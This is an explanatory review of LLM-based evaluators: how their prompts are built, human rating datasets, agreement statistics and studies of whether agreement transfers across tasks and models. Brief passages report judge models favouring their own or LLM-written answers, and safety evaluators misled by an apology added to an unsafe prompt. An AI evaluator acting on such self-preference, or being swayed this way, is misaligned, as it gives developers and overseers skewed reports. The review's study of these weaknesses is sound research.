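# Whether LLM-based evaluators transfer across text tasks, languages and model sizes, and what small evaluators add

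## How LLM-based evaluators are built and checked against human ratings

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it is given. An LLM-based evaluator, or judge, is an LLM used to mark text, such as a pupil's essay or the output of another model. It follows instructions to return a score, a label, or a verdict on which of two texts is better. The method spread quickly from 2023 because human rating is slow and expensive, and the standard automatic measures have obvious weaknesses. BLEU and ROUGE, used for translation and summarisation, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. These counts match human opinion poorly, especially for open-ended writing, where two good answers may have few words in common.

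An evaluator's scores mean little until someone compares them with human scores for the same texts. The evaluator's human agreement is how closely the two match, and most evidence about it comes from English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of the main archive of papers on language technology, counts 650 papers that mention LLM judges. Only 33 of those papers use them in multilingual settings or for low-resource languages, which have little text or labelled data for training models. Researchers still don't know whether human agreement transfers, meaning that agreement found on one task, in one language and with one model also holds for others.

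### What goes in and what comes out

An evaluator's prompt usually opens with a role or a task. Then comes the rubric, meaning the written criteria and score descriptions, and after it the material: a source or a question, and the text up for judgment. The prompt ends with the form that the answer must take, so that a script can read off the result. In direct scoring the evaluator gives one text a score or a verdict. An invented example:

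> You grade summaries of news articles. Rate the summary below for coherence, from 1 (the sentences have no order) to 5 (each sentence follows from the last). Reply with one digit.
>
> Article: On Monday divers found a crack in a pier of the Mill Lane bridge. The council shut the bridge the same day. Buses will take the ring road until June.
>
> Summary: Buses will take the ring road until June. The council shut it. Divers found a crack.

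A sensible output is 2. The facts all come from the article, but the story runs backwards and "it" seems to mean the ring road. In pairwise comparison the evaluator sees two texts and picks the better one:

> Which answer to the question is better? Explain briefly, then finish with A, B or "tie".
>
> Question: Why does bread dough rise?
>
> Answer A: Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps the gas.
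>
> Answer B: Dough rises because it is warm.

Here the output is a sentence or two of explanation and the letter A. Both prompts are zero-shot, meaning the evaluator gets instructions but no examples or further training.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which gave the method its usual name, used a longer pairwise prompt. It lists qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, and tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers. The paper's own tests showed that this instruction doesn't stop order and length from affecting the judgments. The paper also compares pairwise judging with direct scoring. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so 20 systems make 190 pairs per question. Direct scoring avoids this growth but can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores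 to change more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

Some prompts include a reference answer, a known good answer for the evaluator to compare with the text. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on ten mathematics questions. Each question came with answers from two weaker models, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, making 20 runs. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6. When GPT-4 solved the problem separately and its solution was added to the prompt as the reference, the count fell to 3. The sample is tiny, but because GPT-4 had produced the reference itself, the drop suggests that seeing the wrong answers had been misleading it.

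Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, made two changes to direct scoring. They gave the model the task and the criterion and had it write its own list of evaluation steps, which then went into the prompt for every text. The other change deals with a dull practical problem: on a five-point scale models tend to return the same digit over and over, often 3, and almost never a decimal, so that a large share of texts end up tied. Liu and colleagues therefore took the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigns to each possible score $s$ and used the weighted sum

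$$\text{score} = \sum_{s} p(s)\, s .$$

G-Eval scores a text by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model puts probability 0.1 on a 2, 0.6 on a 3 and 0.3 on a 4, the text gets 3.2. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval prompted it 20 times and used the frequency of each rating instead.

### The human ratings

Liu and colleagues took their summaries from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that many later studies have also used. It contains summaries of 100 English news articles by 16 systems, 1,600 in all. Five crowd workers and three experts (people who had written papers or a thesis on summarisation) rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Coherence is whether the sentences build into an organised whole, and consistency is whether the article supports every statement.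 Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is whether the summary includes the important content and leaves out the rest.

The human ratings in SummEval are less reliable than its popularity suggests. Fabbri and colleagues measured agreement among raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the crowd workers and 0.41 for the experts. It rose to 0.71 after the experts reviewed the scores on which they were far apart, with one another's ratings in view. The averaged expert ratings had almost no correlation with the averaged crowd ratings, so anyone who reports that an evaluator matches human ratings on SummEval has to specify whether those ratings came from experts or crowd workers.

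Consistency ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, with all but three systems averaging above 4.6 out of 5. The systems date from 2017 to 2019, and many copied sentences from the article nearly whole, which makes factual errors rare. An evaluator ranking these summaries by consistency is therefore mostly comparing summaries with near-perfect scores.

The standard English dataset for essay scoring comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP). It contains roughly 13,000 essays that pupils in grades 7 to 10 wrote on eight prompts, each scored by two human raters. Every essay has an overall score, and essays on two of the prompts also have scores for attributes such as content and organisation. A newer dataset, ASAP 2.0, contains argumentative essays that pupils wrote from source texts, each with one overall score for writing quality.

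Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench to test chatbots, and it records human judgments as votes instead of scores. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as role play and coding, and each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for the same post with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues also introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

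### Measures of agreement

Write $x_i$ for the human score of text $i$, $y_i$ for the evaluator's score, and $n$ for the number of texts. The Pearson correlation shows how well a straight line relates the two:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}} .$$

The Spearman correlation $\rho$ is the same calculation on ranks in place of scores. Without ties it reduces to

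$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$. Some papers report Kendall's tau instead, which compares the number of text pairs that both sides put in the same order with the number that they put in opposite orders. None of these coefficients registers a constant offset. An evaluator can add a point to every text and lose nothing.

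Mean squared error does register it, because it works on the scores themselves:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2 .$$

For labels and verdicts the simplest measure is exact agreement, the share $p_o$ of cases on which both sides give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects it for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_e$ is the agreement that would arise if each side kept its own mix of answers but handed them out at random. (When nearly all verdicts fall into one category, kappa can be low although raw agreement is high.) Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Suppose $m$ raters label each text and $m_{ij}$ of them put text $i$ in category $j$. The agreement on that text is the share of rater pairs who agree,

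$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j m_{ij}(m_{ij}-1)}{m(m-1)} .$$

With $\bar P$ for the average of $P_i$ over all texts, and $p_j$ for the share of all labels that fall in category $j$,

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar P-\sum_j p_j^2}{1-\sum_j p_j^2} .$$

Both kappas treat a near miss on a scale as no better than a wild one. Essay scoring therefore mostly uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), here in the form that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, give:

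$$\text{QWK} = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij}=\frac{(i-j)^2}{(U-L)^2} .$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of texts with human score $i$ and evaluator score $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share that random pairing would give, and $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest scores on the scale. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Take four texts that humans score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and an evaluator that gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is perfect, so the rank correlation is 1. Not one score is right, so exact agreement is 0. For QWK, the average squared gap between the paired scores is 1, while the average over all 16 ways of pairing a human score with an evaluator score is 3.5. The scale factor cancels, which leaves 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. Two other evaluators of the same four texts make a useful comparison:

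| Evaluator's scores | Spearman | Pearson | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | QWK | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% | −0.23 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.5 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined | undefined | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The first evaluator has the highest correlation with the human ratings, but the second does better on every other measure. Even the third, which doesn't distinguish between the texts at all, has higher exact agreement than the first. Which evaluator is best depends on the task. The first makes no mistakes here in choosing the better of two texts, but with a pass mark of 3 it passes a pupil who should have failed. Its error is the easiest to correct, by calibration, which means adjusting raw scores to the human scale using a set of human-scored examples. In this case, subtracting one point from each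 score would be enough.

A model may be systematically stricter or more lenient than people. On ASAP 2.0, Hong and colleagues had four models from 2024 read the rubric and give each essay one overall score. QWK was 0.48 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.44 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B. It is impossible to tell from these values alone whether a model ranked the essays badly or ranked them well on a shifted scale.

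### What the early studies found

G-Eval's main result is a Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings on SummEval, averaged over the four dimensions, with GPT-4 as the model. The best earlier system, a smaller model trained for evaluation, reached 0.474, and ROUGE-L, a common word-overlap measure, reached 0.165. G-Eval's result is due mostly to GPT-4 itself, because the same method with GPT-3.5 reached 0.401, whereas removing the self-written steps or the probability weighting lowered the GPT-4 correlation only slightly, to 0.500 and 0.502 respectively. A correlation of 0.514 is still not very high, since its square accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ranks.

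Liu and colleagues also warned that GPT-4 may favour text written by LLMs. When they compared news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher average scores, even in the group where human judges had preferred the writers' work. The human judges in that dataset barely agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.07), so it's hard to be sure how much of this is bias. Zheng and colleagues examined whether models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than humans did, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. They considered their data too limited to determine whether the models were biased.

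The best-known agreement figure comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 and a human voter gave the same verdict 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two human voters. The 85% figure excludes ties and pairs on which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped positions, which leaves 859 of 1,343 votes for the first question of each conversation. With all votes included, agreement is 66%, compared with 63% between two humans and 33% for guessing. GPT-4 still agrees with humans about as often as they agree with each other, but "over 80% agreement" describes the clearer cases. Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the competing models, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Someone choosing between two similar systems should expect agreement near the bottom of that range.

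Newer models have superseded every judge in those two papers. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) returned to SummEval with 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). These had 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, and some were released in 2026. The study used a statistical model from educational testing that treats each rating as depending on the summary's quality, the rater's severity, the difficulty of the dimension and the spacing of the scale. Under this method, an evaluator that adds a point to every rating is classed as lenient and is not penalized for it.

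The quality estimates from the 17 models and from all eight human raters had a Spearman correlation of 0.37. Keeping only the seven models with at least 7 billion parameters raised it to 0.41. Dropping the crowd workers as well, so that only the three experts stood on the human side, raised it to 0.69. A change of humans moved the result far more than a change of models did. (These correlations compare whole panels of raters, so they can't stand beside G-Eval's 0.514.)

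Cong and colleagues also tested whether humans and LLMs struggle with the same cases by measuring how far the ratings for each summary and dimension differed from a fitted model's predictions. These deviations had a correlation of only 0.09 between the human and LLM panels. The LLMs had particular trouble judging consistency, with 75% of those judgments falling in the harder half of their panel's cases, compared with 51% for humans. The pattern reversed for coherence, at 35% for the LLMs and 57% for humans. A decent overall correlation can therefore hide a weakness at a particular task, in this case checking a summary against its source.

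### Matching people and being consistent

Besides agreement with human ratings, papers often report two other properties as reliability. Neither implies that an evaluator agrees with people.

One check is whether an evaluator gives consistent scores. Cong and colleagues turned off random sampling in text generation, and with that setting, rerunning the same prompt tests almost nothing because the model should return the same output. A harder test is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Hong and colleagues define instability as the expected disagreement between an evaluator's scores when someone rewords or reorders the same rubric. Low instability is desirable but doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since an evaluator that gives everything a 3 has an instability of zero.

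The other check is whether the evaluator's verdict stays the same when only the presentation of the content changes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each of the 80 opening questions and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The verdicts changed mostly because the judges favoured whichever answer came first. This is a severe test, since even people can't always tell such answers apart. In a second test, they took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Cross-language consistency is a similar check, which tests whether an evaluator gives the same verdict on the same content in different languages.

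In the same paper, adding three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency when the order of answers was swapped from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human voters stayed about the same. Consistency was highest on mathematics and coding questions, at 86%, compared with 36% on humanities questions, even though Zheng and colleagues had found GPT-4 approving wrong answers in mathematics. Consistency checks need no human ratings, so they are attractive where raters are hard to find. They can expose a bad evaluator, but an evaluator that passes them may still be wrong in the same way every time.

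## Three views on which evaluator to trust in a new setting

Suppose an examination board has a rubric and thousands of school essays in Swahili, but no human scores to test an evaluator against. Most published figures on agreement between evaluators and human scorers come from English, and many are for text other than school essays. The board could use the strongest general model available, pay teachers to score a sample first, or set up a small model on its own machines. Researchers have defended each choice, and they disagree mainly about what the board may assume before it has seen any human scores.

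### A strong general model and a clear rubric

Supporters of the general model argue that judging a text draws on the same abilities as reading and writing one. In an early version of this argument, Kocmi and Federmann, who used LLMs to judge translations, wrote that a model that can translate "may be able to differentiate good from bad translations" (quoted in Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng and colleagues, adds that developers often use human feedback to train chatbots to give the answers people prefer, so the models should already have learned much of what people value. If both arguments are right, moving to a new task takes little more than a new rubric.

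Zheng and colleagues also showed voters GPT-4's judgment when the two disagreed. Voters found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their vote 34% of the time. Some apparent evaluator errors may therefore be human errors. But people can also accept a wrong verdict because the judgment is fluent. Chehbouni and colleagues count this among the main difficulties in checking LLMs, whose output tends to look plausible even when it is wrong.

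Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) later tested the premise directly in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They ranked 15 models by the quality of their own answers, then by how well they picked the better of two answers. Both rankings used the verdicts of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as the standard. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 on a set of hard, mostly technical questions and 0.84 on a more open-ended set. These figures depend on discarding over half of the pairs, because GPT-4o changed its verdict on them when the order of the answers was swapped. The method is also somewhat circular, since a model that resembles GPT-4o would do well in both roles. Human votes partly address this concern. When the researchers combined judging ability with a test of instruction-following that needs no judge, the resulting ranking of 23 models had a correlation of 0.94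 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena visitors' votes.

The link between answering and judging looks weaker for single questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models mark answers as right or wrong on 21 tasks. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better markers too. But a model's ability to answer a particular question was a poor predictor of whether it would correctly mark another model's answer to that question, after controlling for whether that answer was right. All 11 models were too generous. The share of answers they passed exceeded the share that were right by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. The link became much stronger when each model first wrote its own answer and then used it as the reference, much as GPT-4 had done with the mathematics questions in MT-Bench. These results are compatible with trusting general models,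 but they mean that the ability to answer isn't enough to make a model a good judge.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five general models as evaluators in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND. The models scored four kinds of material that experts had also scored: school essays, long answers about biology, responses to harmful requests, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. A single prompt containing the rubric did better overall than more elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria or having software optimise the prompt. It also cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with small baseline evaluators. In a pilot on essays and biology, with only three non-experts for each, the best evaluator did at least as well as the people at less than a thousandth of the cost. Newer models have since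 replaced all five, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

AI companies also use general models this way. For its medical benchmark HealthBench, OpenAI had GPT-4.1 apply about 48,000 medical criteria to chatbot answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) recommends LLM graders with clear rubrics where simpler programs aren't enough. It suggests calling the evaluator separately for each quality and letting it return "Unknown" when it lacks information. The advice to use separate calls is in tension with RAND's result. Anthropic bases that advice on experience, without a measured comparison, so RAND's result is the better evidence, at least for models of that generation.

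This view would be hard to defend if strong models could do a task well but still disagreed with experts about other people's attempts, even with a clear rubric and a reference in the prompt. A more common problem is that the model doesn't know the subject. Microsoft (2026) warns developers that an evaluator may give high scores to broken code if it doesn't know the software, so the criteria have to describe correct use. Someone who knows the software has to write those criteria, so the general model contributes less.

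### A new check against people for every task and language

Chehbouni and colleagues argue from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure abstract qualities. A researcher starts with a loose idea such as good writing, narrows it to a definition, chooses a scoring procedure, and applies that procedure. The scores are reliable if repeating the procedure gives the same result, and valid if they reflect the definition.

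Early studies of LLM evaluators relied mainly on what the theory calls convergent validity, meaning that the scores correlate with another measurement of the same quality. The other measurement was a set of human ratings. A correlation of this kind is informative only if the human ratings are valid and both sides are rating the same thing, and Chehbouni and colleagues use the fluency scores in SummEval to show how easily the second condition fails. The human raters scored five summaries side by side, using SummEval's own definition of fluency and its five-point scale. Three later papers gave LLMs quite different instructions for the same data:

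- One substituted its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3.
- Another kept the definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for interruptions in speech, and also tried a scale up to 100.
- A third gave no definition and asked either for the more fluent of two summaries or for a score up to 10.

Each instruction produces a score called fluency, but you can't tell from its correlation with the human ratings which part of fluency both measure. This is worse when human raters disagree a lot, because the correlation can then look higher than it should.

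A valid measure must also cover everything that matters about a quality (content validity) and leave out what doesn't belong to it (discriminant validity). On coverage, Chehbouni and colleagues accept one part of the case for general models, that judging depends on ability at the task, and infer that a model weak at the task may judge it poorly. On discriminant validity, they cite work in which LLMs confused fluency with relevance, and other work in which adding an apology to an unsafe prompt led safety evaluators to label it harmless. They also object to treating human disagreement as noise. People differ over what counts as hate speech, for instance, and an evaluator that gives one consistent answer hides those differences.

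Their remaining doubts concern scale and cost. Evaluators tend to favour text from related models, and developers increasingly use LLMs both to produce training data and to judge the result, which can inflate scores without improving the text. Researchers also once praised Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, for being cheap, but the quality of its data later declined despite attention checks and screening of workers.

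An agreement figure therefore applies only to one definition, one procedure and one group of raters. All three are different for the Swahili essays. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by experiment in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*. They found wide variation across 20 datasets and recommended validating LLM evaluators against human judgments for each task. In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, Doğruöz and colleagues add that researchers tend to do this validation in English, where human ratings are easy to find and validation is least needed.

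Having the teachers score 200 essays would be enough to catch a bad evaluator, but not to choose between two decent ones. If the teachers and the evaluator agree on 80% of the essays, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way with 200 essays, and about 11 points with 50.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper whose examples show that validity can fail, but not how often. Its criticism of human ratings also weakens the obvious remedy, a local check, because that check inherits the faults of the local raters. Anyone who takes the argument seriously has to train the teachers and measure how well they agree with one another before using their scores as a standard. The strongest evidence against this view would be that agreement in one setting predicts agreement in the next closely enough to make most new checks redundant.

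### A small open evaluator, trained or given a procedure

Supporters of small evaluators care about who controls the model as well as how good it is. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, object that commercial models are expensive at scale, that the texts leave the user's network, and that providers change versions without notice. They conclude from tests of 16 small models that reliable automated evaluation "does not require large proprietary models", although no single small model was best at everything. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, object that most evaluators are built for English, which holds back the development of models for other languages. In response, they trained open-weight evaluators on multilingual examples and released the models and the data.

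The examination board may have promised not to send pupils' work to an outside company, and an essay marked in June should get the same mark in July. With an open-weight model, the board can keep the same file for years, and anyone who disputes a mark can run the model again.

A small model might be good enough because evaluating text is a narrower task than writing it. The evaluator only has to return a digit or a letter, and users can make up for some of what it lacks with a reference answer, a detailed rubric or further training on scored examples. That help also limits what the results show. Laddha and colleagues gave each judge the correct answer in their tests of right and wrong answers, so much of the work was comparison, but an essay has no correct answer to compare against. The new multilingual training examples in *M-Prometheus* came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model, so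 a good part of even an independent small evaluator's judgment may come from a large one.

Keeping a model fixed makes its scores repeatable, but it doesn't make them valid in Chehbouni and colleagues' sense. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tests repeatability and validity separately for locally run models by repeating each evaluation and comparing the scores with independent human ratings. A steady evaluator that disagreed with the ratings would count against this view, as would one that did well only on texts resembling its training data. RAND's results already count against it somewhat. On essays and harmful requests, general models beat the Prometheus baselines, which are open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters trained specifically to evaluate text. The DNA-ordering logs were too long for the Prometheus models to process. These models are older, though, and a newer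 small evaluator might do better.

### Where the views are compatible

Many people combine these views. Dev and colleagues recommend a general model with a single rubric as the default, but still urge developers to validate it against experts in the field. Anthropic recommends calibrating closely with human experts at the start, then having humans review only occasionally once the system has proved reliable. Both positions are compatible with the demand for local checks, though they may differ from it on how soon the checking can stop.

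Local checks also fit well with small open models. A check applies only to the model tested, so if a provider replaces that model, the board has to pay its teachers to repeat the check. Bavaresco and colleagues, who want validation for every task, also worry that companies may retrain or retire closed models, making later comparisons impossible. The board could also use more than one evaluator, giving routine essays to a small model and sending doubtful ones to a large model or a teacher.

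The views come apart when human ratings are missing or the budget covers only one option. Then the choice depends on six questions of fact:

- Does agreement carry across tasks? If judging rests on general ability, an evaluator that works for summaries should also work for dialogue, and one check could serve for several tasks.
- Does it carry across languages? A model might understand Swahili well enough to answer questions and still miss what a Swahili teacher would notice in an essay.
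- Does training carry beyond its data? A small evaluator may have learned to apply any rubric it is given, or only to recognise good and bad texts of the kind in its training set.
- Does size buy reliability? Supporters of general models expect larger models to be better judges. The case for small ones needs the advantage to be modest, or confined to hard material.
- Can results from different evaluators be compared? If the board changes models between two years and the average mark rises, the cause may be the pupils or the new model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) investigates this with four sizes of one model and four versions of another.
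- What does a cheap evaluator save? The price per essay is easy to compare, but the teachers' time for a check costs the same whichever model the board picks, and somebody has to deal with the wrong marks.

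## Whether agreement on summaries and essays carries over to other text tasks

The broadest test of whether agreement carries across text tasks is JUDGE-BENCH, a collection from Bavaresco and colleagues. Its 20 datasets hold more than 70,000 texts that people had already judged. Nearly everything is in English, apart from translations from English into German and from Chinese into English, and there are no school essays. Eleven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and open-weight models from Meta and Mistral, judged the same texts. When the human raters' original instructions were still available, the models received them, plus an instruction to choose a permitted answer without explaining it.

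Agreement here means Cohen's kappa where raters chose a label and Spearman correlation where they gave a graded score. For datasets with several ratings per text, Bavaresco and colleagues also estimated an upper bound, the average agreement between one rater and the group's combined rating. A model can exceed this bound because a single human rater is noisy. The table shows selected results for GPT-4o.

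| Texts and property judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Human upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction (LLMBar, ordinary pairs) | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with answers built to fool an evaluator | kappa | 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of one-sentence summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot replies (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Quality of generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
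| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | Spearman | 0.35 | – |
| Plausibility of a reply in a written dialogue (Dailydialog) | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Quality of dialogue replies (Topical Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| English-to-German translation, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| English-to-German translation, 2023 | Spearman | 0.22 | – |

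GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50. The open-weight Llama-3.1-70B had the same average kappa and a somewhat lower correlation of 0.43. Agreement varied widely by task, so these averages are a poor guide to any single one. On recipes, GPT-4o matched the combined human rating better than a typical single rater did. On the safety of chatbot replies, it agreed with people less often than expected by chance.

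Agreement didn't even carry over between datasets for the same task. It fell from 0.63 to 0.22 between two translation sets from the same annual competition, three years apart. Professional translators scored the 2020 set from 0 to 6, while a mix of professionals and semi-professionals scored the 2023 set on a slider from 0 to 100. The translations differed too, and any of these differences could explain the fall.

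The SummEval result is more surprising, because the older GPT-4 had reached 0.514 on the same summaries with G-Eval's more elaborate method. GPT-4o gave one short answer each time, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the unusable answers, about 13% of the total, with random scores. Yet Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model, reached 0.54 with the same simple prompt. Agreement on summaries therefore depends heavily on the model and the procedure, even when the task stays the same.

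### What goes with low agreement

Agreement was among the lowest for safety and toxicity. The models rarely labelled a reply in DICES "safe", choosing "unsafe" or "unsure" instead. When Bavaresco and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a fuller explanation of safety, its kappa on an expert-rated part of the data fell from −0.13 to −0.36. GPT-4o's kappa was also near zero on a set of medical questions, but it gave a usable label only 35% of the time there, and the rest were replaced with random labels. Refusals can't fully explain the low agreement, since Llama-3.1-70B gave a usable label 96% of the time on those questions and did no better.

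Agreement was also low for every model on engagingness, meaning whether a dialogue reply is interesting or dull. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did best on verbosity and the plausibility of replies, while the two Mixtral models did best on coherence and consistency. This counts against using one strong model for everything.

LLM evaluators may disagree with people mainly where people disagree among themselves, and some newer benchmarks fit that pattern. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how chatbots clarify scientific problems, agreement between two LLM judges and humans was weakest on the measures where the human raters disagreed most with each other. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 for the quality of a description and 0.86 for the accuracy of an answer, but only 0.48 for the soundness of a plan, where human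 raters also agreed less.

JUDGE-BENCH shows that disagreement among human raters doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o matches them better on some tasks than on others. The raters of the NewsRoom summaries had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.11, yet GPT-4o came close to the upper bound. On Topical Chat, it reached less than half of the bound. If rater disagreement were the only problem, GPT-4o would have come close to the bound on both.

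Kappa can also be low when the texts are all about equally good. *ES-MemEval* (2026) compared an LLM judge's ratings with people's ratings of two versions of an emotional-support chatbot. For dialogue, kappa was 0.57 for the first version and only 0.19 for the second, even though exact agreement was higher for the second (86.7%, compared with 70%). People had given nearly all of the second version's replies high marks.

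All the models in JUDGE-BENCH correlated more strongly with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features, which LLMs pick up easily, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. They call this speculative, and the comparison also confounds expertise with task, because experts rated the translations and the reasoning, while non-experts rated the NewsRoom summaries and the plausibility of replies. In one part of DICES, experts and crowd workers rated the same conversations, and GPT-4o's kappa was −0.20 with the experts and −0.22 with the crowd workers. This result doesn't support the idea that expertise itself lowers agreement, but it comes from a single dataset on which the models agreed poorly with both groups.

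There is slightly better evidence that evaluators do worse on text written by machines. Every model in JUDGE-BENCH agreed with people more closely about human language than about generated text, though again the tasks differed. *BenGER* (2026) compares human and LLM writing on the same task, solving German legal cases. Its judge's scores had a Pearson correlation with the average human grade of 0.76 on 30 solutions by people and 0.64 on 15 solutions by LLMs. On whether a solution passed or failed, kappa was 0.60 for the human solutions and 0.40 for the LLM ones. With so few solutions, the gap could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the larger study. If the gap is real, an evaluator would agree with people more closely when an examination board uses it to mark pupils' own work than when a company uses it to test a chatbot.

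Changing the prompt did not reliably improve agreement. Asking GPT-4o to reason before answering raised its correlation on SummEval from 0.35 to 0.45 but lowered it on recipes from 0.78 to 0.67. Bavaresco and colleagues tried worked examples and rewordings on three of the hardest datasets and found that they helped some models but not others.

### The same question with models of 2026

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, came closest to repeating this work. They tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets, 12 of them text and the rest images, audio or video. They asked whether an LLM could replace one human rater without reducing agreement within the group.

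The test starts with three human ratings of each text and computes Krippendorff's alpha for them, $R_h$. It then swaps one of the three ratings, picked at random, for the LLM's rating and computes alpha again, $R_m$. Some loss is acceptable because LLM ratings are cheap, and Omar and colleagues allow a tenth of the human disagreement. The condition for passing is therefore

$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1-R_h) > 0 .$$

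To guard against chance results, the software repeats the calculation on 300 random resamples of the texts, and the LLM passes only if the condition holds in about 95% of them. On SummEval, the human alpha was 0.60 and the allowed loss is 0.04, so the mixed group has to stay above 0.56. Alpha averaged 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra in the group, below the threshold, and 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even small losses matter because two of the three ratings are still human, which keeps alpha from falling far.

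With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Using each model's best prompt for each dataset raised this to 47%, which somewhat overstates performance because the prompts were chosen after the results were known. With its best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same as Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

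The dataset mattered more than the prompt. All 11 text models, including a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, passed on CEBaB, a dataset about the sentiment of restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about persuasion. Alpha among the human raters was 0.31, and it fell to 0.06 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the group and to 0.18 with the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. None passed on a dataset about loneliness either, although the human raters agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90. Alpha fell to 0.61 with even the best model in the group, so an LLM can fail badly on a question that people easily agree on.

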